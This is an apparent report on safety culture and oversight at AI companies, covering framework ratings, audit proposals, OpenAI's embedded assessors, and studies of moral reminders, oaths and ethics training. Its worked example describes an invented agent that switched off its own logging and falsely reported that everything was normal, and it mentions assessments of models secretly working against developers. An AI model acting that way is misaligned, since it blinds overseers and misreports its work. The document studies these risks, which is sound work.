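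Small samples also leave a lot of room for chance. If the 40 incidents are a random sample, finding that 12 were reported is compatible with a true reporting rate of about 18% to 45%. A rise from 30% to 60% would be convincing, but a rise to 40% could be chance. The two results are comparable only if the auditors use the same definition of an incident both times.

### Ratings of published frameworks

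Outsiders without access to a company's surveys or records can still read what it publishes. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, rated the frameworks of 12 developers. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, taken mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They considered low scores natural in such a young industry, but calculated that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would reach 54%.

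On risk culture, 8 of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest, with 75%, for a framework that promised regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. Anthropic received 50% because it required periodic training in information security, and xAI received 50% partly because it said it might survey employees about future developments in AI. These scores don't measure whether an engineer at any of these companies can delay a launch. A company could train its staff in information security and still habitually cut short its tests for other risks.

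The ratings of "speak-up culture" are more relevant. Anthropic earned 90% for letting staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, promising to protect them from retaliation and not using contracts to stop them criticising its safety practices. OpenAI scored 25% because it had a whistleblower policy but its framework didn't promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. A company can check fairly easily whether it has kept such promises, for example by counting the anonymous reports and tracking what happened to staff who signed theirs.

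Documents remain weak evidence of culture, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledged, because a company may do more or less than it publishes. They mentioned that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. They also scored whether a process existed on paper, not how good it was, so a company could earn points for committing to an outside audit even if it hired an incompetent auditor.

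The choice of criteria affects the ranking too. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% and 20%. A rival scorecard, AI Lab Watch, which looked at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The ratings cover an older version of Anthropic's framework, from before the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. They are useful for finding missing commitments and for noticing when a company quietly changes "will" to "may" between versions, but they do not measure how staff behave.

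### Proposals for frontier AI auditing

An auditor with access to confidential information could test whether a company does what its documents promise. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for such audits. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system, while those at the higher levels take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. At the highest level, auditors could rule out deception by the company about anything important. The first level matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommended the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers and thought the top two were not yet feasible.

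The most important part of the proposal for safety culture is the access it would give auditors to governance records, staff interviews and figures on how the company divides its computing power, in as much depth as the level of assurance requires. An auditor could then compare what executives say about safety with how much computing power the safety teams received, and ask the engineers whether it was enough.

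Brundage and colleagues also wanted different parts of a company audited on different timetables. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture in depth at regular intervals. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor whatever changes from day to day. Conclusions would lapse once their assumptions no longer held. For example, an audit of safety culture done before a company doubled its staff would no longer count for much.

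Auditors need independence as well as access. In most industries, the company being audited pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardise their terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the AI industry. It also includes experiments with other ways of paying auditors. These safeguards are untested in frontier AI, and even a fully independent auditor could repeat the Snorre Alpha survey's mistake of asking only questions that staff can honestly answer favourably.

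Existing frameworks do little to protect auditors. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named the first four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the programme also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

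The four assessments mostly concern OpenAI's models and the safeguards around them. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will judge the quality of the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. The newsletter thezvi welcomed the programme as a first step but pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. So none of them assesses safety culture, although what the assessors see and hear on site could reveal a good deal about it.

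What Apollo's assessors hear at OpenAI will depend on which staff they may talk to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and that OpenAI will select the staff they can speak with. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who wants to tell them that her manager cut a test short would have to accept that the company will know she asked to talk.

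Apollo also cannot use information from conversations with employees in what it publishes unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule has little effect on technical findings, which Apollo can verify in the logs. It limits findings about culture much more, because what employees say may be the only evidence that they are afraid to object.

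Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for six weeks of work on site from early December and states that its assessors' access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. It may ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce keeps editorial control, takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI declined. The directors responsible for oversight, who sit on a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the full findings, including any withheld from the public.

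Critics thought these conditions fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that such conversations "help you find your blind spots." She also objected that none of the four can read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. This is a serious omission for anyone studying excuses, because messages written at the time show how people justified a decision before they knew the outcome.

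Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and he said nobody had a good answer. He was one of three dismissed researchers who criticised the terms, all closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI had ostensibly dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during outside work on safety. The three researchers have a grievance against the company, but they also know how it deals with outside investigators. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make remaining staff more careful about what they tell an assessor.

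Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argued that an investigation is not independent if the company controls much of what investigators can see. It also reported that the researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material to analyse that they delegated much of the work to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. More time would have helped them regardless of what OpenAI let them see, and the new assessors at least have weeks or months.

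OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

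Some limits are reasonable, because the assessors will work with unreleased models that criminals or foreign governments might want to steal, and a company's Slack contains medical complaints, salary negotiations and gossip. But security doesn't require OpenAI to choose whom the assessors interview. It could give them a list of everyone who worked on a launch and let them pick 20 names at random, under the same duty of confidentiality. The people they picked would attract less suspicion than volunteers, and managers couldn't select only contented employees.

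OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It is to include information on how test results influence decisions to release a model, and would be the first part of the programme to deal directly with how OpenAI makes safety decisions. By then, Transluce's list of declined requests should show how much its assessors could find out for themselves.

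## Reminding people of their moral self-concept

Once a company knows how its staff excuse risky decisions, it can try to weaken those excuses by reminding people, shortly before they decide, that they think of themselves as honest and responsible. Ethics codes, signatures and oaths all rely partly on this idea, and they cost almost nothing. But some of the best-known evidence for them has been discredited, and the remaining evidence supports a narrower approach than most ethics programmes take.

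### How people cheat and still feel honest

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely set out the theory behind such reminders in *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008). They argued that people want to gain from dishonesty but also want to keep seeing themselves as honest, so they cheat only a little to avoid thinking worse of themselves. They called this self-concept maintenance. For example, a person who would never take five dollars from the office cash box may take home five dollars' worth of pens.

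How much people cheat depends partly on how easily they can describe the act as something else. In one of the 2008 experiments, participants exaggerated their results more when the researchers paid them in tokens, which they exchanged for cash moments later. Cheating also depends on whether people have their own standards in mind, and moral reminders are meant to bring those standards to mind. "We ran a focused set of tests" is more comfortable to say than "we skipped half the tests", but an engineer who is thinking about honesty should find the milder description harder to accept.

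In *The Self-Importance of Moral Identity* (2002), Karl Aquino and Americus Reed proposed that people differ in how central being moral is to their self-concept, and that people who see it as central behave better because they would otherwise feel untrue to themselves. Their questionnaire lists nine traits, such as caring, fair, honest and hardworking, and asks people how much these matter to them. *Morality in the flesh* (Scattolin, Panasiti and Aglioti, 2022) quotes a typical statement: "Being someone who has these characteristics is an important part of who I am."

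The questionnaire separately measures how much people want to show these traits to others, for instance through the products they buy. None of the nine traits has much to do with caution or with welcoming bad news, so an engineer could honestly claim all of them and still approve a model that nobody has tested properly.

Researchers have since studied brief reminders of morality, specific promises, and how much people care about being moral in general. A company using this research should distinguish between these, because a result for one is weak evidence about the others. For example, how much people care about being moral may influence their behaviour over years, even if a poster cannot make them care more, even temporarily.

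### The Ten Commandments experiment

In the most famous test of a moral reminder, Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) asked some of their 229 students to write down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and others to write down ten books they had read at school. The students then got a sheet of number grids and had to find two numbers in each grid that add up to 10. Two students, picked at random, would receive $10 for every grid they reported solving. Half of the students kept their worksheets, so nobody could check their claims.

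Among the students who could cheat, those who had listed books claimed 4.22 grids on average and those who had listed commandments claimed 2.77. Students who had to hand in their worksheets solved about 3.1. The reminder therefore seemed to stop the cheating completely, even among people who couldn't remember all ten commandments. Other researchers cited the paper more than 1,600 times in the following decade, and it appeared in policy advice for President Obama.

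Nobody published a direct replication for ten years. Then 25 laboratories in Europe, North America, Israel and Turkey repeated the experiment under a shared plan that Mazar, Amir and Ariely had checked beforehand. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, based their main analysis on 4,674 students from the 19 laboratories that met the conditions. Students who could cheat claimed 0.11 more grids after listing the commandments than after listing books. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, so a reduction close to the original 1.45 is very unlikely. The result did not depend on how religious a laboratory's students were.

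These students hardly cheated at all, so a moral reminder had little cheating to prevent. Among students who had listed books, those who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who couldn't. The difference was larger, at 0.24 grids, among students who had listed the commandments, so if anybody cheated, the reminded students did. FORRT's *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this attempt to repeat the study as failed and records no others.

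The failure is stronger evidence against the reminder than against the theory. People may well limit their cheating to keep a good opinion of themselves, even if having just thought about the Bible doesn't make them cheat less. But a company needs the reminder itself to work, and it can't expect much from a slide about integrity at the start of a release meeting.

### Signing at the top of a form

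People usually sign a form at the end, after they have decided what to write. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Mazar, Francesca Gino, Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people were more honest if they signed at the beginning. Two of their experiments took place in a laboratory, and the third used data from an American car insurer, whose customers had to report how far they had driven and had a reason to understate it. Customers who signed at the top of the form apparently reported about 2,400 more miles per car than those who signed at the bottom. To make the change, an organisation seemed to need only to move the signature line.

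The same five researchers, joined by Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans, later tried to repeat the finding. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (2020) reports five studies of the same idea, with 4,559 participants, and a close repetition of one of the original laboratory experiments, with 1,235. Moving the signature made no difference in any of the six.

While preparing that paper, they had noticed that the two groups of insurance customers differed before anyone signed. In August 2021 Data Colada, a blog whose writers check published research, presented strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month. Ariely, who had obtained the data from the insurer, denied fabricating them. In 2023 the blog also reported signs of tampering in one of the paper's laboratory experiments. Three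 of the 2012 paper's five authors also wrote the 2011 study on dishonesty and moral disengagement whose claims Bazerman no longer stands by.

The 2012 paper is therefore not a good reason to redesign an approval form. However, the replications compared two places for a signature, so they do not show that signing is useless. A signature also lets everyone see who approved something, which may matter for reasons unrelated to the signer's self-image.

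### Twenty-one honesty oaths

Unlike a reminder, an oath commits the person to doing something. A meta-analysis of 124 results found that oaths, pledges and honour codes reduced dishonesty by 0.27 standard deviations, conventionally considered a small effect. Journals prefer to publish successes, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to as little as 0.14. The studies varied so much in wording and setting that it was unclear why some oaths had worked.

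Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Researchers in the field had proposed 98 ideas and voted on which to include. Mazar and Ariely were among the roughly 40 authors, but Zickfeld handled and analysed the data, and the team made it public.

Participants sorted odd and even numbers against the clock and earned about 49 pence on average. They then reported their earnings and paid a 35% tax on the reported amount, so they kept more money if they underreported. The researchers gave the tax to the Red Cross. Before reporting, everyone except a comparison group saw an oath, which they could accept by ticking a box or retyping it.

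Participants with no oath declared 82.3% of their income on average, compared with 86.2% for those with an oath, a difference of 3.9 percentage points or 0.09 standard deviations. All 21 oath groups declared a larger share than the group without one, but only 10 of the differences were statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. The effect varied with the oath's wording, as the selection below shows.

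| What the oath said | Average share of income declared |
|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% |
| I will be honest, to earn my fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% |
| Being honest shows my compassion and empathy | 84.2% |
| I swear on my honour to be honest in this study | 84.5% |
| I am an honest person and will therefore be honest | 84.7% |
| I will give honest information in this study | 85.0% |
| Reporting dishonestly is a fraudulent way to get money | 88.2% |
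| Reporting dishonestly takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% |
| Misreporting is forbidden in this study | 89.4% |
| I will be honest when I report my income from the sorting task | 89.7% |

The most successful oath simply named the act in question. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated its benefit at 8.5 percentage points, or 7.4 after correcting for the luck that usually inflates the best result among many. The proportion of people who misreported fell from 31% to 19%. That is a large improvement for one sentence, although almost one person in five still misreported after promising not to.

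Zickfeld and colleagues found no credible benefit from oaths that appealed to the moral self-concept, whether people swore on their honour, called themselves honest, or mentioned trust or empathy. This fits poorly with the theory of self-concept maintenance, which suggests that "I am an honest person" should be among the most effective oaths. The researchers suggested that such appeals might work better in public, where people can try to impress others.

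The participants' behaviour fits the theory better than the ranking of the oaths does. A quarter of them under-reported their income, but only 28% of these claimed to have earned nothing, which would have paid the most. Mazar and her colleagues would predict that most cheats hold back like this. The participants may have done so to protect their self-image, or because they thought a report of zero would look suspicious.

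Several of the more effective oaths defined dishonest behaviour or included a statement that it was against the rules, which leaves less room for a convenient interpretation. Zickfeld and colleagues did not test the same information without a promise, so the information may explain most of the effect. A company that writes "cutting a planned test short without approval breaks the rules" on its test forms might get much of the benefit without asking staff to take an oath.

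Retyping an oath made little difference on average, but it seemed to make the oath that named the specific act more effective. That oath had a benefit of 12.6 points for people who retyped it and 5.0 for those who ticked a box. Oaths also did slightly better immediately before the report than before the sorting task. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers couldn't show that any oath was better than the plain promise to be honest, so the exact ranking may change in another trial. Their own forecasts of which oaths would do best were hardly related to the results.

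Other trials have also found a small average effect. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, a series of studies in several countries, put it at 0.13 standard deviations. In one of those studies the oath increased dishonesty, perhaps because participants resented it. Commitment to another individual, rather than to a moral norm, did not affect dishonesty. Trials outside the laboratory, on tax returns, exams and insurance claims, have had mixed results or found no effect. So have studies of oaths in business, such as the one Dutch bankers take, according to IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025).

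### Do people who care about being moral behave better?

Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer combined 111 studies of moral identity in *Does Moral Identity Effectively Predict Moral Behavior?* (2016). People who saw being moral as more central to who they are behaved somewhat better. The correlation was 0.22, which would mean that moral identity accounts for about 5% of the differences in behaviour. The correlation was higher in studies that relied entirely on self-reports, and lowest in those that used indirect measures or tried to prompt people to think of their moral identity. This last result is consistent with the failure of the Ten Commandments experiment.

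The link can be weaker still when researchers observe what people do. Scattolin and colleagues told 658 Italian speakers that two pictures had ten differences, and paid them for each difference above five that they reported finding. The pictures had only five, so anyone who claimed more was lying. Moral identity correlated at −0.10 with the size of the lies, which accounts for about 1% of the variation between people.

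*Unrevealing the Hidden Effects of Job Insecurity* (2022), a study of 425 employees in Chinese health care, isn't a good reason to rely on moral identity as a protection against excuses. Zhang, Waqas and colleagues concluded that fear of losing one's job led to less moral disengagement in employees with a strong moral identity. But their own table shows that employees with a stronger moral identity agreed with more excuses (a correlation of 0.39), and that their supervisors more often saw them undermining colleagues (0.52). Both correlations are the opposite of what the theory predicts, though a problem with the questionnaire might explain them.

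An AI company shouldn't use a moral identity questionnaire to choose who approves its releases. The scores predict too little, and candidates can guess the right answers as easily as they can on a questionnaire about excuses. The studies also measured only people's existing moral identity, so they do not show that an employer can strengthen it in an adult.

### When a good self-image becomes the excuse

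A reminder may also backfire. In a 2009 experiment, Sonya Sachdeva and two colleagues asked 46 students to write a short story about themselves, using either words such as "caring" and "generous" or words such as "greedy" and "mean". They then asked the students how much they would give to charity, up to $10. Students who had used the positive words offered $1.07 on average, and those who had used the negative words offered $5.30. The researchers concluded that people who feel they have proved their goodness allow themselves to do less, which psychologists call moral licensing. The students who felt worse about themselves seemed to be making up for it, which is called moral cleansing.

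Moral licensing would be a serious problem for any programme that praises staff for their integrity, but it has not replicated well. Irene Blanken and colleagues failed in all three of their attempts to repeat findings from the 2009 paper (*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, 2014). A year later, Blanken and two co-authors combined 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, with larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalysed that evidence in 2019 using two methods to correct for publication bias. One gave an effect of about 0.18 and the other gave almost none. Moral licensing may be real in some situations, but the evidence is too uncertain to make it a strong argument against ethics programmes.

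Staff who feel bad about a rushed launch may not be more careful next time, so moral cleansing is not dependable either. In *Research on the consequences of employees’ unethical pro-organizational behavior*, Zhao and Qu (2022) surveyed 319 employees in China about wrongdoing meant to help their employer. Those who had done more of it felt guiltier, and the guiltier employees did less for the environment at work. Zhao and Qu suggested that guilt tires people and leaves them less energy for voluntary good deeds. This is a single survey, and protecting the environment is very different from testing a model, but it gives companies no reason to try to make their engineers feel guilty.

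At AI companies, reminding staff of their moral self-concept carries a risk beyond moral licensing. Moral licensing assumes that people know they are allowing themselves something slightly wrong, but staff who joined because they believe in the company's mission may see nothing wrong with a risky launch. If a manager opens a release meeting by reminding them of that mission, she may give them what Bandura calls a moral justification for launching. An engineer who was uneasy about a half-finished test can now tell herself that every week of delay helps a less careful rival.

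No experiment seems to have tested this in an AI company. It fits the meta-analysis of wrongdoing for the employer's benefit, in which identification with the organisation helped to explain why employees who felt attracted to it broke the rules. It also fits *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, an experiment in which business students could gain by lying in messages to another player. The proportion of dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41% when participants signed an oath to tell the truth, although that overall difference could be due to chance. The oath cut selfish lies by more than half but had much less effect on lies that benefited both players.

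People seem to find it easier to keep lying after an oath when they can tell themselves that the lie helps someone. An approval that the whole team believes will help patients is much more like those lies than like selfish ones. A reminder for an AI company should therefore leave out the company's purpose and mention the people who could be harmed, whom a proud team may not have thought about.

### From petty cheating to releasing a model

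In almost all these experiments, one person privately decides whether to take a small sum they know they don't deserve. In the tax game, for example, participants had seen their exact earnings on the previous screen. A release decision, by contrast, involves many people, months of work and a risk that nobody can calculate, and most of them may believe that going ahead is right. An executive can keep a promise to be honest and still approve a dangerous model if she believes it is safe.

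The research applies better to the small factual statements that a release decision depends on. A tester knows how many runs failed, an engineer knows whether an agent contacted an outside server, and the person responsible for the launch date knows whether the team ran all the planned tests. Each of them can misstate the facts slightly and still feel honest, much like somebody who reports 40 pence instead of 49. A pledge such as "I will report every run in which the agent switched off its logging" closely resembles the best oath in the tax game, while "I will put safety first" resembles the ones that failed.

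Even there, the effect could be smaller or larger than in the game, and the trials don't show which. It could be smaller because participants had no deadline and no colleagues who would be disappointed by an honest report. But engineers also have a professional reputation to protect, while participants were anonymous, so the effect could be larger.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave hypothetical work dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, and showed the others no code. The two groups made much the same choices. Nobody made a promise, so the experiment tested a reminder and not an oath. The result suggests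 that reminding developers of general principles has as little effect as reminding students of the Ten Commandments did.

People have nevertheless proposed oaths for AI developers. In 2018 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published a version of the Hippocratic oath for people who work on AI. Engineers in Canada have had a similar ceremony since 1925, in which graduates accept an obligation to do careful work and receive an iron ring to wear on their working hand. Nobody appears to have tested whether either kind of oath changes what engineers do, or to have run a trial of any oath among staff at AI companies.

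Most professional oaths consist of general promises about character and service, the kind that did worst in the tax game. Their supporters could reply that the game is a poor test, because doctors and engineers swear once, in front of their peers, at the start of a career. The oath may then give them a shared standard to cite years later when an employer asks for something improper. That is a reasonable hope, and it resembles the professional community Griffin and her colleagues thought developers lacked. But it depends on colleagues and employers honouring the oath when somebody cites it, which has more to do with the organisation than with anyone's self-concept.

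The normalisation of deviance limits every measure of this kind. The evening before the Challenger launch, NASA asked Thiokol for a signed recommendation. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative in Florida, refused to sign it. Joe Kilminster, a vice-president in Utah, signed instead and faxed the page to NASA. In it, Thiokol acknowledged that the O-rings would be colder than on any earlier flight but recommended the launch, without mentioning that its own engineers objected.

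A signed and fairly specific statement therefore did not prevent the disaster. But McDonald's refusal shows that requiring a signature can help, because somebody has to say yes or no under his own name. NASA's managers needed only one signature, and someone else was willing to sign.

### A statement worth signing

A defensible version for an AI company would be a short written statement about one named decision, which the person responsible signs a few days before taking it. For the invented release meeting about the agent that switched off its own logging, it might read:

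> I will decide on Friday whether to release this agent. I have read the full report on the three test runs, out of 200, in which the agent switched off its logging and reported that everything was normal. We do not know why it did this. Two of our five testers think we should wait. If we have not found the cause by Thursday evening, I will postpone the release.

The text names the decision and the evidence, as the best oaths named the act, and includes the disagreement that Thiokol left out of its page. It doesn't call the manager an honest person or mention the company's mission. In the last sentence, she commits to a condition while she can still meet it or fail to. If she intends to release the agent without knowing the cause, she has to write "I will release this agent although we do not know why it disables its logging" instead, which is hard to mistake for routine paperwork.

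The manager should write the statement herself, since she may sign a lawyer's template without thinking about it. The results on retyping also give slight support to making people produce the words. Companies should use such statements sparingly, because managers who sign one for every minor update will soon do it without thinking.

Only the person with the authority to decide should sign as the decision-maker. If twelve people sign, each can rely on the other eleven, and a junior tester may be blamed for a choice she didn't make. Testers can sign for their own facts, such as the number of failed runs, but they also have to be able to refuse without damaging their careers. Zickfeld and colleagues let participants continue without accepting the oath, because earlier research suggested that oaths work better when people take them freely. Only about 2% declined, but an employee whose manager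 is waiting for the form is much less free to refuse than those participants were.

No trial has tested a statement like this one, and the idea comes from experiments in which people cheated a charity of a few pence. It would probably have the most effect on a manager who half knows something is wrong and has avoided looking closely. A manager who has come to regard three such runs as normal will sign without hesitation, but people outside the team will still see the number in her statement, and they may not be used to it.

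## Training, workshops and assigned dissent

Besides having a manager sign a statement just before a decision, a company can train staff months earlier to recognise excuses, or assign somebody to challenge excuses in the meeting itself. Training often changes how people answer questionnaires about excuses, but there is much less evidence that it changes their conduct. The best of that evidence comes from police forces.

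### Anti-doping workshops

Some of the most direct attempts to reduce moral disengagement come from sport. An athlete who takes a banned drug can call it a supplement, insist it hurts nobody or blame the coach who suggested it. In 2017 European Athletics, which governs track and field in Europe, launched an online course called I Run Clean that begins by asking users about their values. A later project added group workshops, which Codella, Lucidi and colleagues evaluated in *I RUN CLEAN Project* (2023).

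The organisers recruited 39 volunteers, mostly in their twenties, and prepared them with reading and a three-day training camp. Two or three volunteers then led each workshop, ideally for 15 to 20 people. They got participants to discuss values and fair play instead of lecturing them. In five countries, 378 athletes (average age 17) and 238 coaches (average age 49) answered a questionnaire before and after the workshops. It included six excuses for doping, which they rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

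Athletes and coaches both accepted the excuses less afterwards. Codella and colleagues reported the size of the change as partial eta squared, which was 0.022 for athletes and 0.198 for coaches. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. In a before-and-after comparison, however, partial eta squared also depends on how consistently people changed. If every coach's score had dropped by exactly a tenth of a point, partial eta squared would have been 1, its maximum.

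The coaches' figure also doesn't match the test statistic published next to it, which implies about 0.26. The statistics suggest that the analysis covered only about 202 athletes and 133 coaches, far fewer than the 616 people who reportedly completed both questionnaires. Coaches changed more than athletes whichever figure is used, but it isn't clear why. Codella and colleagues suspected that uneven numbers from different countries had distorted the results. Coaches may also have felt more pressure to give respectable answers, since they are responsible for teenagers.

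The study had no control group or follow-up, and it did not measure whether anyone took drugs. People who have just discussed fair play know which answers the organisers hope to see, so politeness may explain some of the change.

### What a control group can reveal

An evaluation of a similar programme in sports high schools, *I Am on Top!*, shows how a before-and-after comparison can mislead without a control group. Among students who took part, the average moral disengagement score fell from 1.77 to 1.61, a drop too large to attribute to chance. But the control group's score also fell, from 1.64 to 1.57, and the 0.09-point difference between the two drops could easily have been due to chance.

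A values-based course for elite teenage athletes in Germany and Austria did better. According to *Answering the call for values-based anti-doping education*, moral disengagement fell by 0.43 standard deviations more among these athletes than in a control group, and was still lower three to four months later. They also expected to feel guiltier if they doped. The estimate is imprecise, so the true benefit could be close to zero.

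Other athletes in the study took a course that only gave information about doping. Their scores fell by 0.31 points, compared with 0.38 in the values-based course, although the researchers could not show that the information course did better than no course. An AI company that already explains its safety rules well may therefore gain little by adding a discussion of values.

### Teaching office staff to reject excuses

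*Can Individuals' Neutralization Techniques Be Overcome?* (Siponen, Puhakainen and Vance, 2020) tested a more targeted kind of training at an energy company's office in the United Arab Emirates, where many employees used weak passwords. In interviews, they defended using a child's name as a password because it was easy to remember, or their mother's maiden name because nobody knew it. Criminologists call such excuses neutralisation techniques, which overlap heavily with Bandura's mechanisms.

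Of the office's 98 employees, 87 attended a 90-minute session. In every session, employees went over the password policy, discussed their own passwords in small groups and learned a memory trick for creating strong ones. In some sessions, the instructor also went through eight excuses, explained why each was a poor reason and demonstrated the damage a weak password could do.

After hearing the excuses rebutted, employees accepted them less than the control group did and had a stronger intention to use strong passwords. Siponen and colleagues reported a significant difference for five of the eight excuses, though one of the five, denying responsibility, would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. The effects were small to medium.

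Two of the three excuses that did not clearly weaken were comparisons: other people's passwords are worse, and I could be doing something worse, such as being lazy. They resemble the remark that a competitor's agent wiped a customer's database. The study was too small to rank the excuses, so it does not establish that comparisons resist training. The effect for "other people's are worse" was 0.036, almost the same as the 0.040 for denying responsibility.

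Three weeks later the benefit seemed to have lasted, but only 20 of the 63 trained employees answered the follow-up survey, and the researchers did not survey the control group again. Employees had also picked sessions to suit their schedules, so the two groups may have differed in ways nobody measured. The researchers asked employees about their intentions but did not check their passwords.

As well as labelling excuses as bad, the training addressed the problems behind them. When employees said they had no time to invent a complicated password, the instructor gave them a quick way to do it. An AI company could do the same. If engineers skip a test because it takes two days, a two-hour version may work better than a lesson on why haste is an excuse.

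Staff can also misuse what they learn. Someone who knows the eight mechanisms can dismiss a colleague's sound argument as "advantageous comparison" without answering it, or phrase her own excuse more carefully. Trainers should therefore teach the name of each excuse along with the question to ask in response, because a question such as "Does our agent meet our own standard?" is harder to use as an insult.

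### Randomised trials with police officers

Two randomised trials measured behaviour after training, although they concerned ethics and fair treatment in general, not excuses. *Proud to Belong* (Harris, Borcan and colleagues, 2025) studied a programme for police officers in Ghana that was meant to revive their original motives for the job and give them a shared identity as "Agents of Change". Twenty months later, trained officers had better attitudes towards citizens and were less willing to cheat in a game played for money. Official records from some districts were also consistent with a short-term improvement in their work in the field.

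*Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors* (Canales, 2025) reports a trial of procedural justice training with 1,854 police officers in Mexico City. Procedural justice means treating people fairly and respectfully whatever the outcome of the encounter. The training improved every measure of procedural justice in the trial, including both officers' views of policing and their behaviour on duty.

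These results are more encouraging than those for one-line moral reminders. A programme that changes how people see their job may have a lasting effect, which a one-line reminder does not. But the results may not carry over well to a launch that staff sincerely believe is right.

*Outcomes of Ethics Training Programs in the Workplace* (2026), a review by Mehdiabadi and colleagues, found that ethics training generally had positive effects, though some results were mixed. It also found that researchers concentrate on how people think about moral questions and tend to measure whatever is convenient. A questionnaire at the end of a course is one example of a convenient measure.

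### Google's moral imagination workshops

An engineer who leaves a course with new doubts still has to persuade her team. She may also wrongly assume that her colleagues have no doubts, and if they assume the same, the whole team may follow a habit that few of them privately support. For these reasons, researchers at Google designed workshops for whole engineering and product teams. *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, which aims to make ethical questions part of what engineers consider their job. Facilitators adapt each workshop to the team's product and usually hold it while the team is still developing its ideas.

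The workshop has four steps:

1. *Reflection.* Team members say what motivates them, what good they expect the technology to do and which values matter most. They then look for places where their current plans don't fit those values, or where the values conflict.
2. *Expansion.* Facilitators present a story, written for that team, about its technology five or ten years from now. It ends on a cliffhanger, and participants take roles and argue against each other. They also consider what different groups of people would need from the product, and use a list of types of harm to think of ways it could hurt someone.
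3. *Evaluation.* Facilitators introduce moral theories as tools for looking at a problem from several angles. The team practises weighing conflicting values and tries to agree on how to resolve one of the conflicts it found.
4. *Action.* The team turns its conclusions into "responsibility objectives", which can go into the product's requirements or the team's regular goals.

Lange and colleagues report that Google held more than 40 of these workshops (more than 50, according to the paper's summary) over about two years. In their experience, participants came to see the value of finding out how their product would work in society and became better at spotting ethical risks, but they give no figures for this. They say that the paper makes a case for the idea without testing it, and that they were studying its effectiveness separately.

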